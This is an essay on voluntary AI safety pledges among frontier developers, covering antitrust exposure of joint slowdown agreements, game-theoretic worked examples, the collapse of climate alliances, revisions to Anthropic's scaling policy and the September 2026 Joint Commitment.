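Precise wording helps customers agree on whether a developer has broken its promise, but it also makes it easier for a regulator or investor to prove in court that the promise was broken. Lawyers may therefore replace "three months of testing" with "appropriate testing", which makes the promise nearly useless for coordination.

Legal exposure also deters breaches. In the earlier worked example, a pledge failed when a breach stayed hidden for three periods, unless discovery cost the breacher about 2.3. If precise wording creates an 80 per cent chance that a discovered breach leads to a lawsuit costing 3, the expected cost is 2.4, which is just enough to make the pledge hold.

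An honest developer could also be taken to court because of an accident or an unfounded claim. If this happens in 5 per cent of periods and costs 3 each time, the expected cost is 0.15 per period, or about 0.6 in present value. That is much less than the developer gains from a pledge that holds, since it earns 12.5 when both developers keep their promise and 4.2 when neither does. So a developer that rejects precise wording because of the legal risk may expect to break the promise often or to gain little from it.

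### Why competition law applies to unenforceable agreements

Competition law, unlike deception law, can penalise a company for making a promise and keeping it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. As Dewey and Husselbee explain, a plaintiff must show that at least two separate firms knowingly committed themselves to a common scheme. The scheme need not be enforceable in court. A price-fixing cartel, for example, raises prices for its customers even though its members could not sue each other for undercutting the agreed price.

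European law takes the same approach. In 1970, the European Court of Justice treated a "gentlemen's agreement" among makers of quinine, an anti-malaria drug, as an agreement under competition law because it faithfully expressed how the companies jointly intended to behave. The clause that kept Rose and Frank's arrangement out of contract law would therefore not have protected it from competition law.

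Private enforcement can make a joint statement more effective, but it can also increase the legal risk to the firms involved. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop the copying of their designs. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild employed inspectors, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules. In 1941, the Supreme Court held the scheme illegal, partly because the Guild acted as "an extra-governmental agency" that prescribed rules and punished violations.

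Firms can lawfully make similar decisions independently. If one developer pauses and its rivals each decide to pause because they are worried about the same danger, they have not necessarily agreed on anything. Public statements can make it harder to tell independent decisions from an agreement. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint is based almost entirely on the companies' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses).

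The complaint doesn't allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. The consumers will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several executives expressed the same fear and made their own plans. But the case shows a legal drawback of publishing a joint statement. Customers can use the text to recognise a breach, and a plaintiff can also use it to help prove an agreement.

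### Which joint safety practices are risky

In American law, some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering their purpose or benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The firms can then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by making products compatible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved those benefits with less harm to competition.

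The FTC and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) listed agreements to fix output among the types of agreement that courts had held illegal per se. An agreement to slow AI development might fall into this category, because the developers would be promising to supply fewer or less capable products than they otherwise would.

The table ranks some proposals by their risk, based on three analyses: Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

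| Practice | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses on its own | Very low | It has not agreed anything with a competitor |
| Sharing signs of attacks, flaws in models and ways to fix them | Low | Each developer still decides what to sell and when |
| Joint safety research | Fairly low | It can improve products, if the developers keep their release plans to themselves |
| A common standard for safety tests | Moderate | It may delay products or exclude smaller competitors |
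| Separate contracts with a shared auditor that can order pauses | Higher | One developer's failed test can stop another's product |
| A joint pause, or joint limits on computing power or release dates | Highest | A court may see a plain restriction of output |

Even information sharing between firms can draw attention from antitrust officials. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division declined to discuss the collaboration but said his team monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

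Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for coordinated pauses. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause similar models until someone has investigated the danger and brought it under control. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme carries little legal risk but probably doesn't achieve much. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make it more effective, but would also help to prove that the developers had an agreement and what its terms were.

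A good motive may not be an adequate defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is beneficial, so firms can't defend themselves by arguing that it is bad for their industry. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since much of the danger falls on people who buy nothing from them. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in litigation to test this.

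This expected legal cost weakens a pledge even if the developers would eventually win. Suppose it is x per period for each developer while the agreement lasts, including for one that secretly cheats. In the worked example, the condition for keeping the promise then changes from d^k ≥ 0.5 to

d^k ≥ 2/(4 − x).

With a two-period lag, the pledge fails once x exceeds about 0.54, less than a fifth of the 3 that a developer earns by keeping its word. A lawsuit over deception makes breaking a promise more expensive, but this cost also makes the agreement less worth preserving.

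Courts have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the association's safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a plastic-conduit maker could sue them under competition law. An agreement can also limit safety efforts. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology.

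A joint statement is less likely to restrict competition if it sets minimum standards, lets any developer join and leaves each signatory free to exceed them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines give favourable treatment to agreements on environmental standards that meet similar conditions. Developers can also reduce this risk by sending sensitive test results to an independent body instead of to one another. These measures do not make a joint limit on the speed of development legally safe, because such a limit restricts competition by design.

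### The collapse of the climate alliances

The UN-backed net-zero alliances in banking and insurance are the clearest recent example of legal pressure on non-binding pledges. Their members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they financed or insured to net zero by 2050.

| | Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2021, with eight insurers | April 2021, with 43 banks |
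| Largest membership | About 30 | About 140 |
| State investigations | Letter to members in May 2023 | Demands for documents from six large American banks in October 2022 |
| Start of the main departures | Munich Re, March 2023 | Goldman Sachs, December 2024 |
| Weaker terms | July 2023: members no longer had to set targets | April 2025: members no longer had to aim for 1.5°C of warming |
| End | April 2024 | October 2025 |

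Munich Re left the insurance alliance because it thought working with other insurers on climate goals exposed it to antitrust risk. Zurich left a few days later. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members, and by the end of the month six of the eight founders had left. The United Nations eventually replaced the alliance with a discussion forum that required no commitments.

The banking alliance survived for two years under investigation by the attorneys general, who alleged that it would "starve" fossil fuel companies of credit. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Canadian and Japanese banks followed, as did HSBC, Barclays and UBS. The remaining members voted to end the alliance.

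No court had ruled that either alliance was illegal. Dewey and Husselbee thought an American court would probably apply the rule of reason to a climate alliance and that opponents might struggle to show actual harm to competition. The timing suggests that antitrust risk drove the insurers' departures more directly than the banks'. The American banks had other reasons to leave, such as the risk of losing business with Republican states.

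The alliances were fragile partly because members lost little besides the joint promise when they left. Many said they would keep their own climate targets. An AI developer could similarly leave a joint safety pledge and keep its own testing policy, but its rivals and customers would lose the common standard for judging it.

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. The states cited the companies' membership of climate groups as evidence of an agreement. In August 2025, a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The ruling shows that a voluntary pledge can help a competition case survive a motion to dismiss, although the judge did not find that the companies had broken the law.

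### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), well before the developers began talking about slowing down. They reviewed proposals for cooperation between AI companies, mainly under European law, and found that several might conflict with it, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. They argued that companies could reduce many of these conflicts through careful design, so the law was not a reason to abandon cooperation.

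The dispute became public after Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He accepted that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. Holland & Knight quote his footnote on government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions.

Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Business Today, he said that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver, but that the three companies could work together on safety without one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Lehane compared their work to safety cooperation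 between airlines.

Both companies could be right, because they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Airlines can share information about accidents while competing on routes and fares, and OpenAI needs no waiver to share information about AI incidents in the same way. But the comparison doesn't cover an agreement to slow development, since airlines that agreed to fly less would be in serious legal trouble, whatever their reason.

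Officials were mostly unsympathetic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest developers from competition. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one by 17 September. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting to form a "cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also called the request for an exemption a ruse, and proposed another way to structure safety talks.

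The proposed exemptions differ in scope. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would cover only the sharing of information about threats, which is probably already lawful. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies most need legal protection for a slowdown, but an exemption covering one would also be the easiest to abuse.

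Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One objected to letting agencies weigh safety against harm to competition, saying that the Supreme Court's decision in the engineers' case arguably ruled this out and that accepting safety as a justification could lead to accepting many other social and economic goals.

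The forms of protection under discussion differ in whom they would stop from suing.

| Protection | Federal agencies | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | Cannot sue over conduct it covers | Cannot bring federal claims over conduct it covers |
| General guidance from the agencies | Unlikely to sue over conduct it approves | Can still sue, though a court may find the guidance persuasive |
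| Business review letter, in which the Justice Department comments on a specific plan | The department is unlikely to sue if the firms follow the plan | Can still sue |
| Law requiring developers to pause at a set threshold | Have little basis to sue over compliance | Have little basis to sue over compliance |

The September lawsuit shows why this matters, since consumers brought it without help from the government. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires pauses, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei moved in this direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

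Official guidance remained limited. The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Phelan, Folio and Worth (2026) reported in August, in *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*, that the Justice Department had resumed issuing business review letters. In September, Woodward said the administration was considering an update to a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. That statement covers technical information about threats, so it offers little help to developers that want to agree on release dates.

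On 3 December 2026, the Justice Department issued a memo on how companies should control their use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a guide to how prosecutors will judge a company's own safeguards. The memo creates no new legal obligations. A developer that wants to know whether it may promise its rivals three months of testing would do better to ask for a business review letter. In its request, the developer could describe the minimum test, confirm that each company would choose its own release date, and explain who would see the results.

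## Changing the statement, leaving it and dealing with firms outside it

A promise to test every model for three months may soon become outdated. If automated tests can eventually do the same work in a week, the other twelve weeks will add no protection. If models start to learn new skills after release, tests before release will miss much of the danger. Signatories will eventually ignore a promise they can never change. But if each of them can rewrite it at will, it will last only until it becomes inconvenient, which is when other people most need to rely on it.

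### Ways to control changes

| Method | What it prevents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A sudden exit that catches rivals unprepared | The firm has to wait even if the old promise has become harmful |
| Published reasons | Changes that nobody notices | A firm can nearly always find a respectable reason |
| Consent of other signatories | One firm weakening the text alone | A single veto can preserve a bad rule |
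| Expiry date | Old promises that nobody bothers to remove | A firm can escape by doing nothing |

In the worked example with two developers, a developer that stops testing without warning earns 5 in the first period and 1 in every later one, which is worth 8.2 in today's terms. If it must give one period's notice and keep testing during that period, it earns 3 and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 6.2. A notice requirement therefore removes the developer's gain from surprising its rival, but does not prevent it from cheating in secret.

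An expiry date can weaken a pledge before the date arrives. If firms know when the pledge will end, they may expect each other to stop keeping it near the end and so stop earlier themselves, as can happen in a race with a foreseeable final round. It is safer to set a date for review and keep the old text in effect until the signatories agree on a new one.

Changes to the statement need not require unanimous consent. A majority rule stops one firm from blocking a sensible correction, although a majority can also weaken the text, as members of the climate alliances did. These restrictions need not apply to a signatory that wants to adopt a stricter standard.

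### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about catastrophic risks, in September 2023. No other developer had a say in it, but many rivals copied its approach.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Under the policy, if a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would "pause training" until its security was good enough.

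Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest safeguards | Anthropic must have them before it trains or deploys a sufficiently dangerous model | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry |
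| If they are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or withdraws the model | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| Public reporting | Summaries of its assessments when it deploys a model | A risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |
| Publication of changes | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

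The company kept the safeguards it already had. The change affected what it would do about more dangerous models in future.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND thought that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

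The new policy also gives a strategic reason. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes another problem. If Anthropic had decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a very costly pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own models when the penalty is so large, but a weaker one against the penalty itself, because an outside panel could have made the judgement instead.

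Karnofsky also preferred to change the policy before it required a pause. He thought that abandoning a promise at the last moment would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments when keeping them became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund assess the change for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have attracted a great deal of scrutiny, while a report that admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

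On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to accept the change, because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Other critics were less forgiving, and the organisers of the November statement on Anthropic cited the change against the company.

Part of the disagreement is about what Anthropic had promised. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival did without them. Someone who had read only the main text would think that Anthropic had abandoned a firm promise in February, while someone who had also read the footnote might think it had only made an existing condition more prominent. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firm promise.

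Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. By July, the policy had gone through four more revisions. Rivals, customers and evaluators cannot delay or refuse a change, but they can find out what changed because Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website, most of the recent ones with a marked-up comparison.

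### Clauses that let a firm match a careless rival

Anthropic had broadened its footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied whenever another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government.

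OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe risks, in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
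- conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about its legal duties, still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

The OpenAI clause has a better trigger than the Anthropic footnote had, because everyone can see that a rival has released a model, though they may disagree about its safeguards. The footnote would have let Anthropic act on a forecast that a rival was about to reach a threshold.

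There is a good case for including a clause like this. In the worked example, each developer abandons its promise after discovering that the other has broken its own. An escape clause makes this response part of the agreement, so customers needn't treat it as a second breach. It also limits how long an honest firm can be exploited, which should make cautious firms more willing to sign.

But a clause that protects one firm can make a group fragile. If five developers have identical clauses, and each has a 5 per cent chance in any period of wrongly concluding that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 23 per cent in one period and 64 per cent over four. Once one developer has lowered its safeguards by mistake, the others have a genuine reason to lower theirs. If an independent body had to confirm each claim and this cut the error rate to 1 per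 cent, the chance over four periods would fall to 18 per cent.

A careless developer that never signed anything can also trigger these clauses. OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay more protective than its rival's, which limits how far they could fall, but that limit depends on the least careful rival.

The argument that one more careless firm adds little risk is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because every badly trained model is a separate source of danger. If each such model independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, five of them create a risk of almost 10 per cent, even though each developer could call its own contribution small.

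An escape clause would be less likely to spread defection if it covered only the kind of safeguard the rival lacked, and if the exception expired after a few months unless an independent body confirmed that the rival still lacked it. Neither company's clause has these limits, and each company decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

### Pledges that wait for other firms

Under a conditional pledge, by contrast, a firm owes nothing until enough others have made the same promise. Suppose five developers are considering whether to restrain themselves. Restraint lowers a developer's own payoff by 2, but if at least four practise it, each of the five gains 3, including one that did not take part. The table shows one developer's payoff if every signatory keeps its word.

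| Number of the other four that sign | Signs without a condition | Signs a pledge that starts at four signatures | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the condition, a developer that signs risks losing 2 for nothing. Its signature changes the result only if exactly three others sign, so signing is worthwhile only if

3 × (chance that exactly three others sign) > 2.

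A developer will sign only if the chance that exactly three of the other four sign is above 67 per cent. If each of the others signs independently with probability p, that chance is 4p^3(1 − p), which is at most about 42 per cent. Developers that decide separately will therefore not sign, even though restraint by four of them would benefit all five.

The condition removes the risk of losing 2, but it doesn't remove the temptation to be the fifth developer. If the other four sign, the fifth earns 3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. Signing is the better choice only if

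4p^3(1 − p) > 2p^4,

which means that p must be below two thirds. A developer that is confident about the others therefore has a reason not to sign. If all five end up signing with a probability of exactly two thirds, the pledge takes effect only 46 per cent of the time.

The arrangement is stable when exactly four have signed, because any that left would end the pledge and earn 0 instead of 1. If all five had signed, one could leave and raise its earnings from 1 to 3 while the others carried on.

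The developers could instead require all five signatures. Nobody could then benefit from the others' restraint without joining, so each would do best to sign. But one refusal would prevent the commitments from taking effect for anyone. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to sign, all five will be willing 59 per cent of the time, and at least four will be willing 92 per cent of the time. The group could also keep the threshold at four and ensure that the fifth would lose more than 2 by staying out, perhaps because large customers bought only from signatories.

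Anthropic included commitments of this kind in an appendix to its 2026 policy. One applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it could. It also promised to delay them if it had a clear lead over everyone else. If a competitor only adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but would not necessarily delay its models.

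The first of these commitments resembles the pledge that needs five signatures, because the word "all" means that a single careless competitor can prevent it from taking effect. Anthropic also accepts that it often won't know whether the condition holds. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about a later Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". The commitment would be harder to escape if its condition named the closest competitors and someone to decide whether they had met it.

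### The calls to slow down in 2026

The slowdown pledge dates from June. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up the company's research and might eventually design its own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic planned to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

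In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories argued that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to coordinate a slowdown did not exist.

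Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. But comments that signatories published alongside the statement show that they had agreed on little. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Google employee Danny Sawyer thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the developers to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

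Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believed that current models were much better to study, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, the only step to which Anthropic committed. The second was the agreement between developers that set off the dispute over antitrust law. The third, an agreement with authoritarian governments, would be a matter for states.

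Dario Amodei's rivals replied to his essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed in the early afternoon that developers needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

They did not all mean the same thing by pacing. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that this was worth the drawbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times. Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. A company could follow Musk's version while its internal models improved as quickly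 as before, which would not address Amodei's fear of AI that builds its own successors. None of the replies set a speed, a starting date or a number of companies that had to take part. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise regard their proposal as a bid for favourable regulation.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, regardless of what anyone else did. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considered the delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months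 apart. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of that time. A small effect is not surprising when one developer acts alone. Its rivals can continue, and Anthropic itself kept doing smaller-scale research. In the five-firm example, a lone developer bears the full burden of restraint and produces no benefit.

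Tech Trenches also doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knows when it had planned to start. The document Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it also means that part of the November announcement was not new. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. They were also about to join some widely followed share indexes, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently did not see it as a serious loss.

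The delay could still matter if it persuades rivals to do the same, which Amodei suggests could happen through recruiting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but suspects that some candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in.

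No rival appears to have matched the delay in the first days after the announcement. OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability thresholds on the same day, but it had already paused its own training in September, before Anthropic did. Each company slowed down for its own reasons. Under a conditional pledge, each would have known in advance what the other would do.

### Developers that will not join

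Some developers may refuse any agreement to slow down. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by others as an opportunity. In the five-firm example, such a company would lose more than 3 by holding back. It would refuse even if its signature determined whether the pledge took effect, so a better-worded condition would not help. The others could go ahead without it if there were enough of them, or ask governments to impose the same duties on everyone.

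American law cannot impose those duties on developers in China. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and that a longer slowdown would let Chinese developers overtake them. If the lead is L months and the leaders slow to a fraction s of their former pace while everyone else continues as before, the lead lasts for

L / (1 − s) months.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. With a nine-month lead, American developers could pause completely for nine months before Chinese developers caught up. They could instead work at half speed for 18 months, or at two-thirds speed for 27.

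Some outsiders learn from the leaders' models, so they might slow down too if the leaders released less. The calculation doesn't account for this because it assumes that outsiders advance independently. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would also extend the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft and copying of American models. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is judged by whether Chinese developers could push the frontier forward themselves.

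These restrictions may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. Trump was unenthusiastic for a different reason, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap.

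Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and a substantial slowdown or pause would be the hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

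As a first step, the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Developers could prepare for the easier agreements by opening their own statement to Chinese companies on the same terms as everyone else. A Chinese developer might accept a ban on helping users make biological weapons and publish its tests for that danger, but refuse any limit on how fast it trains new models. If companies could sign parts of the statement separately, that developer could still sign the rest.

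## Assessing the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a single page, with no separate parts for a reluctant company to choose from. Six companies and President Trump signed it around the time of a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the companies' signatories: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

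Zuckerberg, the head of one of the competing firms, wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had during a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was talking to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped to shape. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD came to the lunch, as did Amazon's founder, but their companies did not sign. The signatories had about a week to agree on a text, which may explain why they left so much out.

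### What the companies signed

The page describes four layers of controls and audits for each company that trains or deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
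3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They added that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

The wording is cautious, saying that the companies "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that such a statement is false. The former official finds the word "will" only in the promise to meet. But the text reproduced by the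 Indian news agency ANI also contains the firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a company that ignored the four layers would struggle to argue that it had only expressed an opinion.

### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", though nobody announced a way to enforce it. Johnson simply called it voluntary.

Trump may have meant only that the companies had given their word, as Rose and Frank's suppliers did when they "honourably" pledged themselves. People could then blame a company for breaking its promise, even if no court would enforce it. That is true of any public promise, although a president's signature draws more attention to this one.

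Trump may also have meant that the government would hold the companies to it. He told reporters that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that it was unclear who would sit on the committee or whether its decisions would have any force. Earlier the same day, he had promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI, which made a threat of punishment less credible. Asked why the rules weren't tougher, he answered that the chief executives "love" America. This is a reason to trust them, but it doesn't explain what they would lose by breaking their word.

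A third possibility is that the six companies would enforce the promise themselves. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "They're really going to be policing each other," but the companies set out no procedure for this. *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Trump also compared the document to a constitution. Unlike most constitutions, it gives nobody the power to settle disputes about its meaning.

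### The deadlines of December 2026

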